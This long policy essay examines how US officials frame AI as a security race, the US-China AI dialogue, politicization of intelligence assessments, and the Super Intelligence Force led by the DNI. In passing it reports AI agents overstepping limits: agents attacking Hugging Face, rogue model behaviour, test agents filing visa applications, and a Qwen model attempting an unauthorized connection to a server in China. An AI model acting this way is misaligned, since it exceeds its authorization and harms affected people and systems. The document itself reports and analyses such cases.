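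American officials have made securitizing moves. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that remark and a stronger claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The claim about attacks is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

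The government has also taken exceptional measures. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using a power it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to The Cipher Brief (2026). The Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models. But a federal court issued an injunction against the Pentagon's decision.

The theory fits less well in other respects. Losing first place in AI is a serious setback for a country, but it is not obviously a threat to its survival. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that AI was "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" it. A leader who believed a technology threatened the nation's survival would normally want more control over the companies that make it. Fudan University's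 *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis of Trump's June directives, describes them as combining light regulation of industry with strong intervention on security.

People who want to slow AI down also describe it as a matter of survival. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. These exceptional measures would stop American companies, while Bessent wants them to stay ahead. Calling AI a threat can therefore lead a government to speed up or slow down, depending on what officials think is dangerous.

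### The argument step by step

The argument that intelligence work feeds an arms race needs five things to happen in turn:

1. Intelligence agencies look for adversaries.
2. Their reports stress what rivals can do.
3. Leaders who read the reports choose speed over caution.
4. The rival government sees this and speeds up too.
5. Both governments pay less attention to the dangers they share.

Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one had, the whole chain would happen only about a third of the time. In practice each step is a matter of degree, but a weak step still weakens the conclusion.

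The best-known academic warning is about talk of a race more than about intelligence agencies. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries feel insecure and discourages cooperation. If a race does begin, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence was thin and that claims of one could become self-fulfilling. Both papers explain how race talk could cause harm, but neither measures how much it has caused.

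For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, some of whom read a short text about national rivalry, the risks of an arms race, or humanity's common interests. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made a race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China even if this meant losing some advantages. Many people agreed with both. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning of an arms race needs to explain the trade-off. Their result suggests that hearing about rivalry does not automatically turn ordinary people against cooperation. It is weaker evidence about officials, who read such material every day and whose careers may depend on not falling behind.

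### Do the agencies point leaders towards rivals?

American intelligence agencies focus mostly on foreign governments. The law directs them to, and Biden and Trump both told them to study foreign threats to or from AI. But the agencies have also written about climate change and disease when asked, so this focus can change.

The second step also holds for the Annual Threat Assessments, whose public material on AI mostly concerns rivals. But the competition exists apart from the agencies' reports. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan that aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and described AI as a new focus of international competition. Agencies also sometimes underestimate rivals. During the 1960s American estimates repeatedly understated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1974.

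### Do leaders respond by going faster?

The Cipher Brief's article shows how a threat assessment can lead to a call for speed. It starts with the 2026 assessment's judgement that China is the most capable competitor and asks whether Washington's response is urgent enough. It quotes one former official as saying that once models are good enough, what matters is how quickly armed forces can put them to use.

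The dates make it harder to blame that assessment for the government's haste. In his AI Acceleration Strategy, signed on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. ODNI did not publish the assessment until 18 March. Hegseth might have read earlier secret reports, but nobody has shown that they changed his mind. The Cipher Brief also complains that funding did not match the strategy.

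Security concerns sometimes made the government more cautious. Klare thinks the White House moved away from its hands-off approach partly because of rogue behaviour by advanced models and the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In June Trump set up voluntary reviews before release, and Commerce Department controls made two leading American models unavailable. The officials involved were worried about risk from the technology itself and about foreign misuse, and their measures slowed American companies, which is the opposite of what the third step predicts. But that month Trump also ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Treating AI as a security matter seems to have sped up military use while sometimes delaying commercial releases.

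### Does Beijing react?

The Fudan researchers call the controls on Anthropic's models an escalation of a "securitization trend". They expect that when one country adopts AI faster for military and intelligence work, others will adjust and feel pressure to catch up. They see Trump's order that the DNI study foreign AI and share the findings with allies as a way to label risks and mobilise partners. On this view, even a careful American estimate might look like preparation for new restrictions.

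This is good evidence of how some Chinese experts read American policy, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government did as a result. Chinese institutions also have an interest in portraying US export controls as excessive. Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a similar complaint on 13 November, telling American visitors in Beijing that he opposed the overuse of security arguments, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

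The evidence about chips is firmer. The Cipher Brief reports that the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but that Beijing steered them away to help domestic chipmakers. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says he sees few Chinese orders while China builds its own chips. American controls probably strengthened that policy, but they did not create it. China set targets for making more of its own chips in 2015, seven years before the main American controls on AI chips.

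China also treats AI as a security matter at home. Its 2017 plan linked AI to national security as well as economic growth, so if the United States dropped security language, that would not remove it from Chinese policy.

### Do shared dangers get less attention?

Attention to one kind of danger does not always come at the expense of another. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. They did not test headlines about China, and ministers have to divide limited time among issues in a way that survey respondents do not. Testing the fifth step therefore requires evidence about governments, and the best available evidence is what the United States and China have done together.

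### The US-China AI channel

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. After a summit in Washington that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

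The United States and China did not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*, which quotes both texts. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November", the wording also used in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), while the State Council promised it "in November".

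Who should set the rules matters more than the choice of name. On 28 September a reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that a bilateral dialogue was closer to the model Washington prefers. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel but that China was also willing to talk to the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the same answer.

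The September texts do not define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in the other country. He thinks each government first needs a domestic law or system that makes companies report serious incidents. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the November round to settle which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. Chinese officials told the account there had been too little time for this in September.

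A security agency could help by checking a rival government's explanation of an AI incident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if an American AI agent got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack. Chinese officials would want their own analysts to check the explanation, and American officials would want the same if the roles were reversed. Without such checks, officials might believe an explanation given over the phone only if they already trusted the government giving it.

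The results since September are modest:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 | Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release |
| 19 | Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen |
| 20 | Bessent announced that they had agreed humans must be involved in major military decisions, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" |
| 21 | A Taiwanese newspaper reported that the next AI dialogue was set for 27 November |

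No written statement issued after the talks includes the agreement on military decisions. China's account said that AI must stay under human control but did not mention limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The new understanding is broader but vaguer than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Three days before the next round, as dated by UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

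Two governments that describe each other as rivals are also discussing accidents, which counts against a strict version of the fifth step. The talks run through economic officials, which also fits poorly with securitization. But the two sides have agreed on little that either could check, and Bessent insisted on 10 November that competition would continue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

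American officials think their lead makes talks with China possible, and Bessent said in May that the discussions were going well "because we are in the lead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this limits what the two sides can agree on. If both are right, Washington could become more willing to talk after an estimate that shows a comfortable American lead, and less willing after one that shows a tie.

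### The British institute's new name

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, so some people saw the new name as a sign that Britain was moving closer to the United States.

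Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was deeply concerned that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. Birtwistle's argument is stronger on bias, because the department explicitly excluded it. Kyle's claim is more convincing on loss of control, since a few months later the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control.

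Kyle's speech looks like securitization because he gave it at a security conference and spoke of threats to citizens. But he did not ask for exceptional measures, and the institute still cannot stop the release of a model. The new name probably affected which harms the British government studies, but there is no good evidence that it made anyone build AI faster.

### Can intelligence calm a race?

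The missile gap offers evidence for both sides of this debate. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, some American analysts predicted that it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. Photographs from the first spy satellites then helped analysts correct the figure, and in September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Better intelligence had removed the main reason for alarm, yet the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

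The same episode is evidence against the idea that secret assessments alarm people less. The Gaither report, a secret 1957 study that warned of Soviet missiles, leaked to newspapers within weeks. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because of secret photographs from U-2 aircraft, but would not reveal them to reassure voters. In October 1961 a Pentagon official publicly announced that the United States was ahead. The news calmed Americans but may have frightened the Soviet leadership. Some historians think it humiliated the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba.

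There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of precaution, *s*, is the chance that its AI is safe. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures hostility between the teams.

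Suppose two teams both know the size of the leader's advantage, *d*, where an advantage of 1 equals the speed a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If the leader sets its precautions at *s*, the trailing team can overtake only by setting its own just below *s* − *d*, so its payoff from overtaking is also just below *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), so it prefers defeat as long as *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to *d*/*e* without losing, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*.

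In the model, an advantage of 0.4 and hostility of 0.5 give a 20 percent chance of disaster. If threatening language doubles hostility to 1, the chance rises to 60 percent. It also rises to 60 percent if hostility stays at 0.5 but an accurate report shows that the advantage has halved to 0.2. The three researchers found that the danger tends to grow as teams learn more about each other's abilities, which is a reason to doubt that good intelligence would calm a race.

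But governments, unlike the teams in the model, can talk, sign agreements and inspect each other, and intelligence can help them do it. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972, they promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check on the other. Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) listed ten ways to verify an agreement on AI. Half, including satellite images, energy monitoring and customs records, need little or no access to the other country. These could help check a limit on the size of data centres, but they would be nearly useless for checking the Shenzhen understanding, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer or a program approved a strike.

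### Companies and money

AI companies would have raced without any reports from intelligence agencies. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to produce a competitor. A few months later Microsoft, which is American like Google, put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google.

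Money also explains why Trump can call AI a race and still resist regulating it. After the Shenzhen summit he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If he were thinking only about a Chinese threat, he would have no need to mention the value of companies. An executive who wants to protect that value from regulation also has a good reason to tell officials that China is close behind, whether or not an intelligence agency agrees.

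### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The rival explanations predict different things, and researchers could look for them:

| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Threat reports drive the race | Officials cite assessments when they decide to go faster, and Chinese plans change after American assessments appear |
| Commercial competition drives it | Companies shorten safety tests when another American company releases a model, whatever China does |
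| Good intelligence calms it | Officials accept delays or limits after an estimate shows that they had exaggerated a rival |
| Security concerns about the technology itself slow it | Officials delay releases after tests or accidents, even when rivals are close |

The events of June 2026 give some support to the last row. The other rows depend largely on secret government papers and private company records. Courts and Congress can obtain company records, so historians may be able to test the commercial explanation sooner than the one about threat reports.

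Researchers could now run an experiment that gives serving officials the same facts about a Chinese model, written as a race, as a shared danger, or as a plain estimate with a likelihood and a level of confidence. They would then ask the officials to divide a budget between faster development and safety tests. If officials who read the race version put much more money into development than those who read the plain estimate, the problem would lie mainly in the language. If both groups put in just as much, rewriting the reports would not help. Running the same experiment with Chinese officials would be much harder, but it is the only way to test whether each country's reports frighten the other.

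The talks with China offer another test, because Bessent has said they depend on an American lead. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. If a later estimate puts the gap at two months and the United States continues the talks, Bessent was wrong. If it ends them, the timing should show whether officials were reacting to the new estimate or to something else, such as a trade dispute.

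## Can the assessors stay independent of the officials they serve?

An official estimate of the American lead in AI could affect chip controls, talks with China and the case for regulating companies at home. Officials who have already taken a position may want an estimate that supports it, and some of them can fire analysts who give a different one. People in intelligence call it politicization when anyone's policy preferences, including an analyst's own, change a judgement. The danger is unusually direct for AI because the Director of National Intelligence now also leads the White House's work on AI policy.

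### How close should analysts be?

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's estimates office for 15 years, made the classic case for separation in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949). He wanted analysts close enough to officials to know what they needed, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. Someone who has helped design a policy will find it hard to report that it is failing.

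The political scientist Willmoore Kendall reviewed Kent's book that year and objected that Kent's analysts would describe the world to leaders without helping them change it. Robert Gates, who led the CIA's analysts in the 1980s, also thought analysts wrote irrelevant papers when they did not know what officials were trying to do. But at his 1991 confirmation hearings for CIA director, former colleagues accused him of slanting work on the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration. He denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

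Both arguments apply to AI. An analyst who never talks to the Commerce Department could spend months on Chinese chatbots while its officials are deciding on a chip licence. But one who helped write the chip rules would be a poor judge of whether they work.

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner found that leaders usually ignore intelligence they dislike. They pressure agencies to change it when they have publicly committed to a policy and face strong opposition at home, because they then need the agencies' support to win the argument. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson ignored an estimate by Kent's office that doubted the domino theory, the idea that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbours would follow. By 1967, he was publicly claiming progress in the war while protests grew. Officials pressed the CIA to accept the military's lower count of enemy forces,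 and its director gave way.

Pressure can change an assessment without anyone lying. On the scale American intelligence agencies use, an analyst who puts the chance of an event at 46 percent must call it "roughly even", and one who puts it at 44 percent can call it "unlikely". Few analysts could defend a difference of two points, so a hint from a superior could be enough to change the word.

### What the law protects

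Under the 2004 law that created the DNI's post, national intelligence should be objective and independent of political considerations. Directive 203 turns that principle into rules for written work. The law also requires the DNI to give analysts someone they can go to with complaints about bias or politicization. This analytic ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate and start inquiries.

These protections depend heavily on the DNI, who appoints the ombudsman and can dismiss members of the NIC. Analysts have no legal way to stay on the council if the DNI wants them to leave.

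In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, the US intelligence community's analytic ombudsman, reported to senators on how intelligence about foreign interference in the 2020 election had been handled. Analysts working on Russia complained that officials had delayed or softened their findings. Zulauf also found that some analysts working on China had been reluctant to share their work because they disagreed with the administration's China policy. Similarly, an analyst who favours a pause in AI development might overstate the chance of an accident, and a rule that protects analysts only from their superiors would not prevent that.

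### The National Intelligence Council since 2025

In March 2025 Trump invoked a wartime law from 1798 to deport Venezuelans he accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Venezuela's government directed the gang. On 7 April the National Intelligence Council concluded that the Venezuelan government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, and the council recorded their view.

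The memo became public in early May. Days later Gabbard, then the DNI, dismissed the council's acting chairman, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicization of intelligence. The New York Times then published emails in which Joe Kent, her acting chief of staff, had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the President. Her office's explanation is hard to accept when Kent's own reason for changing the text was political. The case also fits Rovner's account closely, because Trump had committed himself in public and opponents were fighting the deportations in court.

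The CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments that same year, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). The Reuters story, published on 3 November, was based on interviews with eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. The council had relied on the CIA for analysis of subjects such as Iran and Russia, and it had also lost staff. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

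The CIA's spokesperson, Liz Lyons, replied that the agency "participates fully" in providing assessments through the President's Daily Brief and the council. Both accounts could be true, because an agency can review assessments without writing them, and Banco and Landay also report that the CIA kept sharing intelligence with the council and working with it on some reports. An official has since said that the CIA is co-authoring some assessments again.

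Two former officials and a current one made the more serious claim that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House's views because they fear retaliation. They did not say which topics the analysts avoid, so their claim is not evidence that anyone has softened a judgement about AI. Some of the critics named in the story, including a former CIA analyst whom the administration had fired, also had reason to be unhappy with it. But the two dismissals in 2025 were public, so analysts could conclude for themselves that disagreeing with the White House was risky.

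According to NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a longer copy of the Reuters story, the FBI also withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks in late 2025. It did so after Joe Kent, who by then ran the center, tried to investigate the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, which FBI leaders thought exceeded his authority. The Federation of American Scientists wants to model an AI hub partly on that center. The hub would need the FBI's evidence on the theft question, and it could lose access in a similar quarrel.

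The council's position may be improving under Clayton, who took over as DNI in August 2026. A US official told Reuters that Gabbard had not used the council and that Clayton "recognizes the value" of it. He has also resumed briefings to Congress on election threats, which Gabbard's office had stopped. If the official is right, the council's position depends on who is DNI, and another change could weaken it again.

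### Who leads the Super Intelligence Force?

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, saying it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI and would protect Americans' interests. Clayton chairs it, with three vice chairs. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the vice chairs' careers.

| Leader | Present post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | DNI | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets; federal prosecutor in New York |
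| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition | Government and private lawyer |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm |

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*), as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). David Sacks, who had the White House AI job before Clayton, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants.

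The task force must report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, within 120 days. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or 12 February if counted from 15 October, when the members adopted their charter. According to Hindustan Times, the charter requires the report to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The task force will look at dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their safeguards.

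Clayton has said little in favour of slowing down. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Later in October he said on Lara Trump's television programme that the government should stay informed while "not holding people back".

Clayton has been much firmer about responsibility. On the same programme he called the government "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Asked about AI products that hack websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He cited Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. An analyst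 studying the control question would also want to know how often such tests go wrong and how likely the next failure is to do serious harm.

### Would its report be an intelligence assessment?

The table compares the standards for an intelligence assessment with what officials and reporters have said about the task force's report.

| Standard | The task force's report |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts write it | Four senior officials lead the work, and the President's science advisers will evaluate the main risks |
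| It contains no policy recommendation | It must recommend what role the federal government should play |
| It is independent of political considerations | It goes to Trump, who has already ruled out federal regulation |
| It gives likelihood and confidence | No known requirement |
| It records dissent | No known requirement |
| It uses all available sources | Possible, since the DNI can call on every intelligence agency and the task force will consult companies |

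This makes it a policy review, which a government can properly write. Clayton does not break Directive 203 by leading it, because the directive governs the agencies' analysis. But readers may take a report from the DNI as the agencies' own view. If the report called the danger from unreleased models "manageable", a senator might reasonably assume that analysts had reached that judgement by weighing the evidence, when it could be a compromise between the Treasury and the Pentagon.

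The charter's question about excessive regulation is fair, since rules can delay useful products. An even-handed review would also ask what happens if the government regulates too little. The sections on risk may answer that, but Trump has made warnings about too much regulation much more welcome than warnings about too little.

Senators are already treating Clayton as a manager of AI policy. On 17 November Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to him at his intelligence office (Senate Commerce Committee (2026)). They asked the task force to start a national "grand challenge" in which government and industry would use AI to find and fix software flaws. They also asked it to develop security standards for the AI agents that do this work. If Clayton agrees, analysts who later conclude that attackers are still ahead of defenders will be judging their own director's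 programme.

The senators' letter mentions a test by the AI company Cohere, which found that a Chinese Qwen model had tried to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China. The senators accept that this does not establish deliberate malice. Whether someone designed the model to do it is a question about foreign intentions, which would suit an intelligence analyst, and the agencies may have sources that Cohere lacks.

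On 3 December members of the task force met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The officials and companies also repeated the reassuring assessment of the encryption flaws that the government had made with the companies' help. The assessment may well be right, but their agreement on it would not give a bank an independent opinion.

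### Judging one's own suppliers

Intelligence agencies have long bought from private firms, but they have rarely had to estimate the danger from what they bought. The NSA could buy a satellite receiver without having to judge whether the receiver might act on its own. An agency assessing frontier AI would have to judge whether its own suppliers' products can be controlled. Its analysts could even use a company's model to help draft a judgement about that model.

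In July 2025 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and the DIA, gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon plans to add models to its internal AI service, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Trump has also told the agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy only systems that people can control. If an agency's analysts judged that a supplier's model was likely to act beyond its authorization, its managers might have to stop using a tool they had just bought.

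Officials can also press assessors to overstate risks. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over contract terms, and its officials might welcome an assessment that made the company look dangerous. An assessment that overstated one supplier's risks and understated another's would be politicized in both directions.

Staff also move between government and the AI industry. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he retired as director of the NSA. ExecutiveGov notes that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, previously worked on national security for Amazon Web Services. Such moves bring in expertise that the agencies badly need, and they are usually legal. But an analyst who hopes to work for an AI company in two years has a reason not to offend it, even if nobody at the company asks for anything.

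A criminal law bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests, unless they get a waiver. A past job is therefore not a conflict in itself, but shares an official still owns could be one. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Sacks left his White House post when his time as a special government employee ran out. Unless the government has rehired him, the law probably does not cover his advice to the task force.

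The evaluation of risk has a similar weakness. Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to his science council in March 2026, and both signed the accord in September. They know the technology far better than most officials, but they would be helping to judge "model control and accountability" in an industry that made them rich. In June, before the task force existed, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

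Clayton's preferred approach comes from finance, where he says regulators worked with the industry to find ways to measure risk, but that history is mixed. In 2004, years before Clayton chaired it, the SEC started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were both in the programme when they collapsed in 2008, and the SEC's chairman ended it that September, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. Cooperation with the industry can produce better measurements, but someone outside the industry has to check them.

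### The case for Clayton's double role

Before October, no single official was clearly responsible for AI risk. The NSA set the threshold for testing, the Commerce Department restricted two models without waiting for its own testers, and companies could not easily tell whom to call. If a warning about an AI accident gets lost once the task force has set up its reporting system, Congress will know whom to question.

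Clayton also sees the President more often than most officials who work on AI, and he is used to combining the views of 18 intelligence agencies. A chair without that experience might struggle to get the Pentagon and the Federal Trade Commission to share information. Kendall would have approved of an intelligence chief who knows what decisions the President faces.

His conduct so far gives his defenders some support. Gold reports that he has received mostly positive reviews in Washington. He is considering mandatory incident reporting even though Trump opposes more regulation, so he is not simply repeating the President's position.

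Much of this is a reason to have a coordinator, though not necessarily the DNI. Sacks did the job without running any intelligence agency, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, already shares the work on the accord with Clayton. In his announcement, Trump did not say what authority the task force would have. The DNI has no legal power over the Commerce Department or the Federal Trade Commission, so Clayton's influence there comes from the President, who could give it to someone else. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the task force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

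The double role may also make companies less open. According to Stan, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The Justice Department has its own AI task force, which organizes criminal and civil cases and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). A company might tell an analyst about a near miss in confidence, but it would hesitate if the analyst's director also worked with prosecutors.

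William Casey is the nearest precedent. As Ronald Reagan's CIA director, he had a seat in the cabinet and argued strongly for particular policies. In 1985 his agency helped produce an intelligence estimate that supported allowing arms sales to Iran, which the White House already favoured. The Tower Commission, which investigated the resulting scandal, concluded in 1987 that the CIA had come close enough to advocacy to cause concern, though it could not show that anyone had ordered a false judgement. William Webster, who replaced Casey, declined a cabinet seat.

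### Which safeguards would help?

Four safeguards could separate the agencies' judgement of AI risk from the task force's recommendations, and each has a record.

| Safeguard | What it could do | Who could weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate by the NIC | Show what analysts think before officials add policy | The DNI, who can dismiss the council's members | The council kept its conclusion on Venezuela in 2025, but two leaders lost their posts |
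| Recorded dissent | Let an agency disagree in writing | Agency heads who stay silent, or editors of a public version | The State Department restored a deleted judgement in 1969 |
| Ombudsman | Give analysts somewhere to complain | The DNI, who appoints the ombudsman | Zulauf reported bias from two directions in 2021 |
| Outside review | Bring in people who do not work for the DNI | Whoever chooses the reviewers | The Team B exercise of 1976 |

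The 1969 case shows how dissent can work. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was telling the public that the Soviet Union was trying to build a force that could destroy American missiles in a first strike. The CIA's director removed a paragraph expressing doubt about this from an estimate, but the State Department's intelligence bureau, which Laird did not control, restored it as a dissenting footnote. On AI, the Department of Energy's intelligence office could dissent in the same way, because its laboratories test models and it answers to the energy secretary. CAISI is outside the intelligence community and cannot dissent formally, but the NIC could print its view.

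Outside reviewers are independent only if the person choosing them wants independence. In 1976 the CIA let a panel known as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, reassess Soviet power. Its members already thought the agency underestimated Moscow, and they concluded that it did. Much of what they wrote about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. A panel of only AI executives, or only people who want a pause in AI development, would be just as predictable.

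An ombudsman usually acts after the damage is done, so a separate estimate that includes dissents is probably the best place to start. Congress could help protect the estimate's independence by giving the council's chairman a fixed term and requiring the DNI to explain any early dismissal to the intelligence committees. In 2004, the Butler Review similarly recommended that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee be chaired by someone beyond influence, and so probably in his last job.

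If the NIC wrote its judgement after the task force had published its recommendations, Clayton would have a public position to defend, which is the danger shown by Rovner's cases. When the task force met the companies on 3 December, ten weeks remained before the later of its two possible deadlines. The NIC wrote its flawed Iraq estimate in less than half that time. Ten weeks would be enough for a short, careful paper on the control question, though not for a full estimate of AI risk. Clayton could send the paper, with any dissents, to the President and the intelligence committees before he finished his own recommendations.
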